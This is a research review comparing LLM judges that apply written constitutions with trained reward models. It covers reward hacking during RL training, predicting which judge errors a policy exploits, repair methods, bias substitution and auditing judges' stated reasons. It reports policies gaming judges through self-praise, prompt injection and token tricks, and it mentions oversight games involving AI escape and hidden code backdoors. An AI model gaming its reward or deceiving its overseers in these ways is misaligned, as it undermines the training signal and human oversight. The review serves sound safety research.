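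A more direct test would keep the judge fixed and strengthen the policy, but results from such tests are mixed. In Wang's experiments, tripling the policy's size raised the fooled fraction under only one of four judges, by 0.04, and the rise disappeared once he corrected for misread answers. Mahmoud and colleagues found similar growth in exploitation for policies of 7 to 32 billion parameters under one weak judge. But Raychev and colleagues found that larger policies peaked sooner against a reasoning judge with 4 billion parameters. Their 8-billion-parameter policy was twice the judge's size, whereas nearly all of Wang's judges were at least as large as the policy. The gap between policy and judge might therefore matter mainly after the policy overtakes the judge.

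Wang tested one combination near that point, in which the Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters solved 58.5% of the held-out problems and the larger policy solved 61%. That judge's fooled fraction reached 0.3 after 18 steps, compared with 17 for the Qwen judge with 1.5 billion parameters. Wang saw no sign of a gap effect, but the two judges come from different model generations, and both fooled fractions ended so close to 1 that neither could have risen much further.

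Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, offer a more general model of the gap. They had language models play games in which an overseer tries to catch or resist an opponent, and gave each model a separate Elo rating for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer wins with probability

1 / ( 1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400) )

Between a floor and a ceiling, each rating rises linearly with the model's general ability, as measured by its Chatbot Arena rating. If the slopes of the two lines, m_G and m_H, are equal, only the difference in general ability matters, which is the pure relative version. If the slopes differ, the absolute level also matters.

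The slopes differed from game to game. Better models improved more as overseers than as opponents when judging debates, finding the killer in the party game Mafia, and preventing an AI's escape in a simulated crisis. Ability helped the attacker more when the task was hiding or finding a backdoor in code. Better models mostly produced more backdoors that worked, but these were no harder to detect than weaker models' working backdoors.

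With a gap of 400 general points between the weak model and the strong one, estimated oversight success rates range from 9.4% for the simulated crisis to 51.7% for debate, where guessing gives 50%. The estimates assume the best number of intermediate overseers between the two models. They support the concern about weak judges, but the opponents were only prompted to be deceptive. No model was trained against an overseer's verdicts, so the games don't measure how quickly optimization finds an overseer's errors.

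### A change of instructions with a larger effect than a change of judge

One experiment in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* counts against the claim that instructions matter little. Training a 4-billion-parameter policy on its own verdicts raised the share of its wrong answers that a judge of the same size accepted from 65% to 91%. For a 14-billion-parameter judge from the same family, the share rose from 57% to 77%. The larger judge accepted fewer wrong answers, but it still accepted most of them.

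Changing the procedure helped far more. When the prompt told a judge to recompute the solution, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. When it had to commit to an answer of its own before using the policy's, it accepted 1.2%. The paper explains this with a short argument. A judge that reaches its answer independently, and accepts only an exact match, will accept a wrong answer only when it has made the same mistake. So

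share of wrong answers accepted ≤ 1 − (judge's accuracy on those problems)

The limit here was about 7%. A judge that claims to recompute the answer but accepts far more than the limit must be letting the policy's answer influence its own. When the independent check was the reward, the judge accepted no wrong answers during training.

This helps the case for judges that follow instructions, because a standard trained reward model can't be told to solve the problem before it sees the answer. But the protection depends on the judge's capability, and for a judge that solves only 30% of the problems, the limit is 70%. The judge in this experiment could also reason, while the policy had to answer without reasoning, so the judge was effectively much stronger. As in best-of-n sampling, the judge also has no single answer to commit to for most principles.

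### Predicting which errors a policy will exploit

A judge's error matters only if the policy produces responses that trigger it. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, turned this into a prediction that researchers can make before training. Their judges saw the correct answer to a mathematics problem and decided whether the policy's answer matched it. Even so, some judges accepted a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as correct. For each of 14 such patterns, Lyu and colleagues calculated its exposure, the expected number of rewarded examples per training step:

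responses per step × share of responses with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

In one run with 256 responses per step, 2.1% of responses cited an "advanced algorithm" as evidence that the answer was correct, and the judge accepted 61% of them. The judge accepted 90% of responses that asserted correctness and promised a proof, but only 0.6% of responses did this. The exposure, or expected number of accepted responses per step, was 3.3 for the appeal to an algorithm and 1.4 for the promise of proof. The policy exploited the appeal to an algorithm first.

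The starting policy produced only 19 examples of such patterns in 174,760 responses, so the researchers added them to its fine-tuning data at controlled rates. They trained the policy against seven judges in 36 main runs. Exploitation occurred in 12 of these runs, and in all 12 the pattern with the highest exposure was exploited first. Using the judge's acceptance rate alone, the first exploit could be identified in 6 of the 12 runs, and using the policy's starting rate alone, in 2. In six further runs with two rare patterns added, the researchers recorded their predictions in advance and correctly identified both the pattern that would be exploited and the period in which exploitation would begin.

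Neither a judge's general accuracy nor its size was a good guide to whether policies would exploit it. One judge fine-tuned to verify answers had a balanced accuracy of 97.9%, but policies exploited it in all three runs on hard problems. The model it was built from scored 93.3%, and policies exploited it in one run. Fine-tuning had raised the judge's acceptance of "{" as an answer from 13% to 63%. The smallest judge, xVerify, has 0.5 billion parameters and specialises in checking answers. It accepted no pattern on more than 0.4% of problems, and no policy exploited it. A much newer Qwen judge with 35 billion parameters accepted "{" on 85% of problems.

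Exploitation also occurred only on problems that were hard for the policy. A judge accepted about a fifth of the policy's responses to these problems, so an accepted exploit was often the only rewarded response in its group. The researchers estimate that GRPO gave such an exploit about 2.6 times the advantage it would have had on easy problems.

These results suggest that the choice between absolute and relative capability is too simple. Training reinforces outputs that the policy writes and the judge wrongly accepts. Improving either model changes which outputs those are, but not always in proportion to general ability. The same calculation should work for a trained reward model, so it doesn't favor either form of reward. It also covers only patterns that someone has listed, and it predicts only the first exploit. In six runs, a pattern with a higher acceptance rate became established later.

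### The same text with a stronger reader

If capability matters this much, constitutions seem to have an advantage. When a better model becomes available, the developer can give it the existing text and immediately have a better judge, without collecting any labels.

Developers can also reuse old comparison labels by training a larger pretrained network on them, and the resulting reward model should withstand more optimization. This narrows the advantage of a written constitution, though upgrading its judge requires no such training and its text doesn't become outdated as old comparisons do. No published experiment appears to have upgraded both kinds of reward and compared the gains.

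A more capable judge may also interpret a constitution differently. In mathematics, it gets closer to the right answer, but when a constitution leaves room for interpretation, it could apply a reading that is more consistent yet further from what the writers meant.

The main reply to the upgrade argument is that the policy grows stronger as well. Kenton and colleagues expect developers to use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the judge permanently one step behind. In the model of Engels and colleagues, if both sides gain Δ points of general ability, the overseer's odds of success are multiplied by

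10^((m_G − m_H)·Δ/400)

Suppose the odds start even and both sides gain 400 points. The overseer's chance of success rises to 76% if its slope is 0.5 higher than the opponent's, and falls to 24% if its slope is 0.5 lower. Upgrading the judge along with the policy can therefore make oversight more or less likely to succeed, depending on the task, and nobody has measured these slopes for a judge that applies a constitution to a policy in training. *RewardDance* (2025) suggests a similar pattern in visual generation, where larger generators seemed to need correspondingly larger reward models to reach their potential.

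Debate can let the judge benefit as the policy becomes more capable. Kenton and colleagues trained the same policy to write solutions and to criticise them in up to 150 words. The critic's reward was 1 minus the solver's, and the judge read both sides. Accuracy peaked at 74.7% with the critic, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% when training used the correct answers. It also stayed near its peak for much longer. With the weakened judge, adding a rebuttal raised accuracy almost to the normal judge's level with a critic alone.

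The judge's resistance improved even though the judge and its standard stayed the same, so the material a judge reads can matter as much as its ability. The method needed a cap on length, because without one the critic won nearly every debate by writing more. The critic's instructions made little difference, since training led to the same adversarial nitpicking whether the prompt asked it to confirm correct solutions or to attack every solution.

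### Policies more capable than any judge

The experiments provide little evidence about policies whose actions no available judge can check. Wang's policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and his judges gave verdicts without reasoning. He cites earlier work in which exploitation jumped abruptly as agents became more capable, and testing two policy sizes can't rule out such a threshold. The policy in Kenton and colleagues' runs was far stronger, but at its peak it led the judge by only about six percentage points. The two models also had similar architectures and training data, and the researchers caution that a gap between people and a superhuman system could produce different kinds of failure.

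Kenton and colleagues, Lyu and colleagues, and Wang all detected hacking by checking responses against known answers, which don't exist for most of what a constitution covers. In creative writing, Raychev and colleagues had to rely on another model's judgment of quality. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive but unsound arguments to be harder to recognise on subjective questions.

The exposure calculation should still apply to stronger systems, but a stronger policy may make persuasive errors that aren't on any list of known patterns. The limit on an independent judge also still holds, but it gives the least protection on problems the judge can't solve. Upgrading the judge no longer helps at that point, because the policy is the strongest model available to read the constitution.

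## Whether a written standard is easier to repair

Even when developers can't upgrade the judge, they can still correct the particular errors that the policy exploits. Advocates of written principles expect this to be easier with text, because adding a sentence takes minutes and retraining a reward model can take days or weeks. But the speed of a repair doesn't show how much further optimization the repaired reward will withstand, and a quick repair that fails after a hundred training steps may be less useful than a slow one that lasts.

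### The two repair cycles

| Step | Trained reward model | Judge with written principles |
|---|---|---|
| Find the exploit | Read the policy's responses | Read the policy's responses |
| Correct the reward | Collect preferences that cover the exploit, or change the loss, then retrain | Add or reword a principle |
| Check the reward | Score known exploits and ordinary responses | Score known exploits and ordinary responses |
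| Check it under optimization | Train a policy and look for new exploits | Train a policy and look for new exploits |

The cycles differ only in how developers correct the reward, and the running times reported by Liu and colleagues suggest that this step can take a small part of the total time. Fine-tuning one of their non-reasoning judges took one or two passes over the data, each lasting about 10 hours on eight GPUs. A full policy run took about 120 hours and used 32 GPUs for the policy, plus another 32 for a reasoning judge. With their distilled reasoning judges, deceptive responses surged after 700 to 1,000 steps, or roughly 70 to 100 hours. Adding a sentence to a written standard instead of retraining a judge would have saved less than a day, and the developer would still have needed three or four days of policy training to see whether a similar exploit came back.

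Liu and colleagues got their labels from a model, however, and the saving is much larger when people have to supply the preferences. Sun and colleagues note that Meta collected human preferences weekly, over five rounds, to keep the reward model for LLaMA-2-Chat up to date with the policy's responses. That project used about 1.4 million comparisons in total.

Some repairs to a trained reward model are just as quick as adding a sentence to a constitution. If a program can measure the feature being exploited, such as length, developers can subtract a penalty from the score without retraining the reward model. A written constitution has a clearer advantage with faults that are easy to describe but hard to measure, such as flattery.

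### One added principle for each bad habit

SALMON, from 2023, is an early example of repair by text. Sun and colleagues trained its reward model on preferences paired with principles, and turned some of the principles into their opposites. Under the negative version of the conciseness principle, for example, a response should avoid the question. They found that adding these negative versions helped the reward model understand prohibitions.

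While training a policy, Sun and colleagues noticed three habits that received undeserved reward. The policy gave high-level advice instead of a concrete solution, praised its own answers, and taught more than the user asked for, such as by adding similar examples after solving a mathematics problem. They wrote one principle against each habit and kept using the same reward model, with no new preference data.

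SALMON calls these additions "markedly effective", but the passage doesn't count how often each habit appeared before and after. The finished assistant scored 7.4 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, compared with 6.9 for LLaMA-2-Chat. The training method also included coded bonuses for length and for multilingual responses, so we can't tell from that score how much the three principles contributed. SALMON is therefore good evidence that a text-based repair can be fast, but only weak evidence of how well it works.

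It also shows that developers can repair an instructable reward model with a sentence, even though they fitted it to preference labels.

### Rules that the judge failed to apply

Liu and colleagues tried to repair a judge in the same way and failed. After preliminary experiments, they changed the judge's prompt to include the rule against responses crafted to win high scores, and formatting meant to prevent a response from being mistaken for instructions. Policies still learned the deceptive mix of refusals, self-praise and prompt injection.

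The researchers then changed the format, content and structure of the gold judge's prompt to target this pattern, and added rules to its system prompt, which the model should give priority over other text. OpenAI had also trained this model, gpt-oss-120b, to resist prompt injection. The judge still failed to detect the pattern after several attempts at changing the prompt. Liu and colleagues give no detection rates, so some versions may have helped a little. But this was an easier test than a repair would face in training, because the policy had written its responses before the new rules existed and could not adapt to them.

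SALMON's repairs seemed to work and these did not, perhaps because SALMON's filled a gap in the text, while these addressed an error by the judge. If no principle discourages self-praise, a judge can reward it without misreading anything, and a new sentence fills the gap. Liu and colleagues' judge already had a rule that covered the deceptive responses but didn't recognise that they broke it. Another sentence helps here only if it makes the judge better at recognising them. Changing the judge's procedure may work better, as it did in *More Convincing, Not More Correct* when the judge had to commit to its own answer first.

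A repair that works on the examples at hand may not work elsewhere. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tuned a judge's prompt on 15 code directories until it exactly matched human labels 80% of the time. On the full set of 54 repositories, the same prompt matched them only 51.9% of the time. If the 15 directories were among the 54 and all counted equally, agreement on the other 39 was about 41%. Developers who edit a prompt until it handles a few known failures are fitting it to those failures, much as they would fit a reward model to too few labels. They need fresh examples to check the repair, which takes up some of the time saved by editing a prompt.

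### Repairs to the structure of a rubric

Several recent methods change how a rubric turns into a reward, and two of them come with measurements of quality during training.

*Rubric Dropout* leaves the criteria unchanged but ignores a random 30% to 50% of them at each training step. All responses to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A stock phrase that satisfies only one criterion earns nothing on steps where that criterion is dropped. The researchers trained Qwen3 policies with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and used Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the gold judge.

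| Qwen3-8B, science questions | Peak gold score | Fall from peak by step 600 |
|---|---|---|
| All criteria | 67.5 | 21.5 |
| About 30% dropped | 69.4 | 18.0 |
| About 50% dropped | 69.8 | 16.4 |

Dropping half the criteria prevented about a quarter of the decline. The advantage lasted through a longer run of two passes over the data, so dropout did more than delay the decline by a few steps, though it didn't stop it. The gains were smaller on medical questions, where dropping half the criteria didn't improve results for the smallest policy. Each result comes from a single run.

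The method works less well when criteria overlap. If three criteria reward nearly the same thing and each has a 50% chance of being left out, all three are left out together on only 12.5% of steps, and on the rest at least one still rewards the exploit. Dropping similar criteria as a group removes all three on half the steps, and this improved gold scores further for every policy size on both subjects.

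*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) changes how the judge's verdicts add up. Under a weighted sum, a policy can make up for a missed emergency referral by adding easy advice. The paper's method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria for each prompt into two to five groups, and a group counts only if the response meets every criterion in it. If qᵢ is 1 when the response complies with criterion i and 0 otherwise, a group earns

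(total weight of the group) × q₁ × q₂ × … × q_m

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has three equally weighted criteria. The policy makes the correct referral 20% of the time and meets each of two easy criteria 90% of the time, independently. Under a sum, a small improvement on any criterion raises the expected reward at a rate of 1. Under the product, the rate is 3 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 2.43 for the referral and 3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.54 for an easy criterion.

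ProRubric also rewrites each group as a single description that ends with a failure clause, which names something that makes the whole group fail, such as delaying urgent care. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical prompts and measured both coverage (the usual rubric score) and appropriateness (a score on physicians' criteria not used in training).

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
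| None (untrained policy) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria, grouped word for word | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

*Both scores come from DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the judge, averaged over three runs.*

Grouping the original criteria recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness without rewording them. The repair is quick because developers regroup the criteria only once, before training. But the policy trained with ProRubric still ended well below the untrained policy. In a separate set of runs, appropriateness under the weighted sum fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps and ended at 23.8. Under ProRubric, it was 50.3 at step 50 and ended at 35.3, so most of the decline came after step 50. Because the groups' scores are still added together,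 a policy can make up for failing one group by satisfying another.

The failure clauses provide a rare measurement of how much an added prohibition helps. Before training, the researchers inserted a needless high-risk test into existing answers. This raised the reward by 0.3 points under a weighted sum, lowered it by 1.4 with the criteria grouped word for word, and lowered it by 5.8 under ProRubric. After training, the failure clauses had improved appropriateness by only 2.3 points, which is within the spread between runs. A prohibition can clearly penalize a known fault and still do little to improve a policy that has had 300 training steps to adapt.

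Developers can also look for exploits before training begins. In *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), one language model wrote a response that met every criterion in a rubric but was still bad, such as an answer that correctly names Paris as France's capital and then places it in Asia. A separate judge confirmed the fault, and another model revised the rubric so that the response lost points. This cycle ran up to seven times per rubric. On nine sets of response pairs, average accuracy rose from 70.1% to 77.1%, although the number of criteria hardly grew.

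When the attacking model described possible faults without writing a response that had them, accuracy was just 71.7%. Repairs based on unconfirmed faults sometimes penalized good responses. Policies trained with the repaired rubrics did best in 13 of 15 comparisons with other ways of generating rubrics, but Yang and colleagues describe their evidence on reward hacking as indirect. The comparisons cover finished policies, so they don't show whether the repairs delayed overoptimization.

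### When removing one bias feeds another

A repair can remove the fault it targets and still leave the policy worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, showed this with a trained reward model that they corrected for length. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct against a Skywork reward model, with the reward

reward model's score − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

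They did four training runs at each of three values of λ. With no penalty, accuracy and stated confidence stayed at the original model's levels.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers (AUROC) | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, open questions | 0.56 | 0.41 |

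The penalty shortened responses, as intended, but the policy became more confident and less accurate. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change, so a developer who checked only length and MMLU would have judged the repair a success. Lamparth and colleagues call this side effect bias substitution and argue that optimization moved from length to confidence, partly because shorter answers leave out the hedging that reward models tend to penalize. The penalty may also have caused some of the effect directly, since dropping caveats and intermediate steps is an easy way to shorten a response and could make answers more confident and less accurate even if the reward model didn't favor confident answers.

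They also tested a published method for removing the relationship between length and reward from a trained reward model's scores. Across all responses on the AlpacaEval benchmark, the average size of the correlation fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-n compares only responses to the same prompt, and among those the method overcorrected. All four leading reward models now tended to score shorter responses higher, and in three of them this new bias was stronger than the original one. On the GSM8K mathematics benchmark, however, the correlations were positive, and in the same four models they were larger than before the correction. Quality, measured by length-adjusted win rate, fell in two cases and rose in two others.

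A simplified model shows why the same repair can help one policy and harm another. Suppose that the reward is length + confidence + quality, and that each trait is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 in the original policy's responses. If the developer removes length from the reward, the policy that KL-penalized training would ideally reach changes its average of any trait by

−(correlation of that trait with length) / β

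where β is again the strength of the KL penalty. At β = 1, if longer responses tend to be better, with a correlation of 0.5, removing length lowers average quality by half a standard deviation. If longer responses tend to be worse, with a correlation of −0.5, quality rises by the same amount. And if longer responses tend to be less confident, removing length makes the policy more confident, as happened in the experiment.

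These correlations occur in the policy's responses, so a fixed test set of other responses can't reveal them. Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score computed only on such a test set can always distinguish a successful repair from a harmful one, even if it includes the true quality of every test response. They recommend optimizing at least two different policies against the repaired reward and measuring length, confidence and sycophancy in the results. They reviewed 30 published repair methods and found too little reported about any of them to rule out substitution.

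### Whether an added principle would have the same effect

The formula depends on how much weight the reward gives each trait, not on where that weight came from. If a sentence telling a judge to ignore length changed its scores exactly as the correction did, the policy would change in the same way. Lamparth and colleagues state their theory for any reward that is a single number, including a judge's score, but their experiments cover only trained reward models.

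A written principle can be more selective than a penalty on every token. "Don't reward material that doesn't help the user" doesn't penalise useful detail, so it should do less harm when longer answers are often better. But the judge has to tell useful detail from padding, and changing one sentence of its instructions may also change its other preferences. A judge told to favour brevity might also mark down caveats, which would encourage overconfidence.

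A fairly small experiment could settle this. It would repeat the length study with a prompted judge and compare a token penalty with an added principle that shortens responses by the same amount. Until someone runs it, developers should expect substitution with both kinds of reward and check for it in the policy's responses.

### The next exploit

Bias substitution is related to an older argument in AI alignment known as the nearest unblocked strategy. When designers forbid a high-scoring behaviour they don't want, similar behaviours usually still score well for the same reason, so the optimizer moves to the closest one that the new rule doesn't cover. For example, suppose a judge gives higher scores to answers that are claimed to be correct, even when the claim is unverified. If the developer forbids the policy from praising its own work, the policy may start citing a reviewer who supposedly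 checked it. Each such rule removes one behaviour without correcting the judge's tendency to reward unverified claims.

Lyu and colleagues tested part of this argument by repeating four of their training runs with a coded rule that withheld reward for one known exploit. In all four, the policy exploited another pattern. Before training, they predicted the new exploit from each remaining pattern's exposure (its expected number of rewarded examples per step), and they were right in three of the four runs. The judge's acceptance rate alone didn't identify any of the new exploits. So the next exploit was usually the one the policy could most easily find and get rewarded for, not necessarily the one most similar to the blocked pattern.

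*Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) followed repairs over a longer period, in simulations that included pharmaceutical patents and credit cards. The researchers kept adding rules to close the loopholes that a model found, but new loopholes accumulated through all 100 rounds. Many outputs satisfied the wording of a new rule while using the same underlying exploit, because the rules targeted its visible form. Loopholes found by reinforcement learning also survived these rules much longer than those found by searching only over prompts.

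The main reply is that a real optimizer has limited time, so repairs only need to delay exploitation until training ends. Lyu and colleagues' results give this some support. In their main runs, the step at which exploitation began was roughly inversely proportional to the pattern's exposure. An incomplete repair that lowers a judge's acceptance of an exploit from 60% to 6% should therefore make that exploit take about ten times as long to begin. Blocking a pattern with an exposure of 3.3, when the next highest is 1.4, should slightly more than double the time before exploitation starts.

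If all the remaining exploits are rare enough, training will end before the policy learns any of them. Before the researchers added exploits to its training data, their policy wrote so few exploits that exposure would have stayed below 0.03 even if the judge had accepted every one. That is about 70 times lower than the exposure for any pattern that a policy exploited first, and the control runs showed no exploitation in 300 steps. But the experiments used small policies and 14 known patterns, and the coded rule blocked its target every time. A sentence in a judge's prompt may not be as reliable.

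An invented example shows how a faster repair can also be less durable. Suppose training needs 1,200 steps, each change to a judge's text holds for 100 steps, and each retrained reward model holds for 400.

| | Changing the text | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Repairs needed | 12 | 3 |
| Time to make each repair | 1 hour | 40 hours |
| Total, if developers notice each exploit at once | 12 hours | 120 hours |
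| Total, if finding each exploit takes 20 hours | 252 hours | 180 hours |

*Invented numbers, for illustration only; the time spent training the policy is left out.*

Repairing the text is ten times faster than repairing the reward model when developers notice exploits immediately, but slower overall when each exploit takes most of a day to find. None of the studies above measured how long the two kinds of repair last against the same exploit, so either could work better in practice. Changing the text is most useful when developers can find exploits before the policy has spent many steps learning them.

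## Whether a written standard is easier to audit

Written principles seem to have their clearest advantage when developers inspect the reward itself, which they have to do to find an exploit before the policy has learned it. Anyone can read a constitution and object to a sentence in it, and a judge model can give reasons for a score. Critics reply that the score still depends on how the judge reads the text, and that its stated reasons may not be what caused the score. A clear and sensible constitution can also make developers more confident than the judge's behaviour justifies.

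Both sides can be right, because an audit can check three different things:

- An audit of the standard checks whether the stated aims are the right ones and whether anything is missing.
- An audit of ordinary use checks whether scores on typical responses follow the standard.
- An audit under search checks whether scores still follow the standard on responses that someone selected or wrote to score highly.

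Only an audit under search measures resistance to optimization directly.

### Reading the standard

Writing a standard down makes the standard itself much easier to audit. For example, anyone who added up the weights in Mahmoud and colleagues' rubrics could have seen before training how little the rubrics penalised faults.

A constitution written in prose has no numerical weights to inspect. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) translates Claude's constitution into separately scored criteria and uses AI feedback to set an initial weight for each. A reader can then see how much each kind of behaviour counts and change its weight. But the initial weights come from a model's feedback, so the reader is checking one interpretation of the constitution.

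Auditors of a trained reward model have to reconstruct a standard from the preference labels. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) does this by having a language model propose principles that could explain the labels, merging similar principles, and keeping those that best reproduce people's choices.

Clifford and colleagues found that very different lists of principles can fit the same labels. They had two models each derive a list from PRISM, a dataset of people's preferences in conversations with chatbots. The lists predicted held-out choices almost equally well, at 65.7% and 66.0%, though each missed about a third. One list favoured responses that understood the user's concern and considered relationships, while the other favoured inviting the user to say more and giving practical cashflow advice. An auditor who saw only one list could easily mistake it for the standard behind the labels.

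*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) checked which response each of the principles from Constitutional AI favoured in two preference datasets. In more than half of the pairs, every principle either favoured neither response or was irrelevant. Written principles that sound important may therefore decide few of the comparisons needed to assign rewards.

Public approval of a constitution can also be weaker evidence of people's values than it seems. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) notes that most people agree when asked whether an AI should follow a principle such as "respect autonomy", but many of them may never have considered it seriously. The paper suggests wording the same principle in different ways and checking whether people endorse it consistently. It mainly criticizes preference labels, which have the same problem, so this is a reason to doubt both written constitutions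 and trained reward models.

### The same text with a different reader

Clifford and colleagues argue that researchers should evaluate "constitution–executor systems", where the executor is whatever turns a list of principles into a choice between two responses. They tested such systems on three preference datasets with six language models. For each principle, a model voted for one response or marked the principle as not applicable. One executor chose the response with the most votes. Another was a language-model judge that read all the principles and chose a response directly.

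A model also refined the principles, discarding those that rarely applied or often gave the wrong answer and rewriting borderline ones using examples where they had given right and wrong answers. Many of the refined principles include exceptions. One example is to prefer concrete detail unless the user asked for brevity.

| Measure | Original principles | Refined principles |
|---|---|---|
| Judge and majority vote choose the same response | 73.4% | 78.4% |
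| Two models vote the same way on a principle | 72.2% | 73.0% |
| One model votes the same way when asked again | 80.5% | – |
| Judge's accuracy on held-out human choices | 64.5% | 65.5% |
| Majority vote's accuracy on the same choices | 60.7% | 64.6% |

*Votes count only where both voters considered the principle applicable. Guessing would give 50% on every measure.*

Refinement made the choice of executor matter less, but it barely changed how often two models agreed on what a principle favoured. It also removed most of the judge's lead over the majority vote. A developer with good principles could therefore count a separate vote for each principle, instead of asking for one overall verdict, and lose little accuracy. An auditor could then see which principles decided each comparison, although a language model would still cast the votes.

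Agreement rates between models show what may happen when a developer replaces the judge. Two models disagreed on about 28% of votes, but some of that is noise, since a single model disagreed with itself on almost 20% when it voted again. If every vote has the same chance of departing from the model's usual reading, that chance is about 11%, and the two models' usual readings differ on about 14% of votes. If all the noise instead comes from cases that are coin flips for both models, their settled readings differ on about 8% of votes. On either assumption, replacing the judge would permanently change roughly one vote in ten, even if the text stayed the same.

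The size of the change depends on the models. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on only 65% to 67% of votes. DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o agreed on 79.9% (plus or minus about seven points), almost as often as a model agreed with itself.

Upgrading to a better judge therefore invalidates part of any earlier audit. The audit of the standard still holds because the text is the same, but the developer has to check again how the judge applies it in ordinary use, as they would after retraining a reward model. They can limit the work by running the old and new judges on stored responses and having people examine the cases where the two disagree. Clifford and colleagues recommend using such unstable cases to find principles that need revision.

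Language models generated these principles to explain preference data, and some of the original principles were very narrow, such as a preference for more specific hashtags. People might write clearer or vaguer principles.

### Whether a judge's reasons explain its scores

Written reasons would make ordinary use easier to audit if they reflected what produced the score. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, tested whether they do, using five open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters to judge summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so neither was better. The researchers changed only the labels, which attributed each summary to either a language model or an older extraction program.

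Researchers first gave the judges false labels and then revealed the true ones. With an ordinary prompt, the judges changed their verdicts in 76% to 85% of cases. Even when false labels didn't change the verdict, they could change the explanation. In such cases, about 43% of Mistral's explanations and 25% to 35% of Llama's used language that fitted the label, compared with at most 10% for the other three judges. An auditor reading those explanations would have found reasons for a difference that didn't exist.

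Asking judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before deciding didn't help. They still changed 76% to 82% of their verdicts after the true labels appeared. That fell to between 5% and 22% when judges first had to write notes on each criterion, with quotations as evidence, and then base their scores on those notes without changing them.

The researchers also padded one summary with redundant text, which a policy in training could learn to do. Padding shifted ordinary verdicts towards the longer summary by 4 to 11 percentage points. The shift was 9 to 14 points for judges that considered the criteria first and at most 2 for judges with locked notes. Tapwal and colleagues tested only small judges on one task and report no confidence intervals. They also point out that an explanation can remain stable when labels change and still not give the real reasons for the verdict.

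Other evidence on whether language models state their reasons accurately is mixed. *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026) inserted reasoning that made a model leave out an item it normally named, then asked why the item was missing. Models tended not to give the inserted reasoning as the cause. But *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning every hint that affected it, so an omission alone doesn't prove the stated reasons are false.

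A second language model may not check the reasons reliably. In that 2025 paper, gpt-oss-20b looked for reasoning in which a model admitted a hint's influence, and human annotators confirmed only 36% of the cases it flagged. In *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026), three judges rated explanations of why a system had denied a request. They gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5 for correct reasons, but these ratings barely predicted whether an explanation's advice would have got the request approved (AUROC of 0.56 to 0.62).

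One judge reached 0.97 when asked whether changing the facts named in the explanation would change the outcome. This suggests that auditors should test whether a judge's stated reasons affect its scores. If the explanation cites a missing warning as the reason for a lower score, the auditor can add the warning and see whether the score rises.

### What a trained reward model lets auditors do

Auditors can test a trained reward model in the same way, often with less computation. The model doesn't produce written reasons, but it returns the same score for the same input, so one comparison is enough to measure the effect of an edit. If a judge samples its verdicts, auditors need repeated runs to separate the effect from noise. Developers can make a judge repeatable by always taking its most likely output, but a judge that writes out its reasoning is still slower to query.

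Scoring a response with a reward model takes little compute, so some tests can be exhaustive. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (Christian, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) scored every token in a model's vocabulary as a response to a prompt, which identified the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) used this method as part of a study of ten leading open-weight reward models, whose values differed systematically depending on which pretrained network they started from. New reward models trained from different networks on matched preference data showed the same kind of difference, which an audit of the preference labels alone would have missed. However, one-token answers are very unlike normal responses, and nobody can list all responses of ordinary length.

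Auditors can also measure how a reward model responds to a written principle that it never reads. *Constitutional sensitivities of LLM reward models* describes a small test of two reward models with 2 and 3 billion parameters. GPT-4o-mini rewrote 200 responses to fit each of a set of principles that about 1,000 Americans had helped to draft. The simplest measure of sensitivity to a principle is the average of

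r(response rewritten to fit the principle) − r(original response)

Both reward models were most sensitive to the principles that an AI should have good qualities and should tell the truth. These results are preliminary. The author notes that a rewrite by GPT-4o-mini probably raises the score anyway, for example by improving the formatting.

The test then divides each principle's effect by the total for all principles, which doesn't remove this shared gain. Suppose, as an invented example, that any rewrite adds 4 points, fitting one principle adds 1 more, and fitting a second adds 2 more. Their shares would be 45% and 55%, even though the second principle has twice the effect. Rewriting the same responses without a principle and subtracting the average gain from each principle's effect would fix this.

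*AI Alignment at Your Discretion* avoids rewriting by using pairs of responses on which two principles conflict. It ranks the principles by how often each one agrees with the human choice in these conflicts. Reward models fitted to a dataset closely reproduced its ranking, but the policies trained against them prioritised the principles differently. So even an accurate audit of a reward model doesn't replace an audit of the resulting policy.

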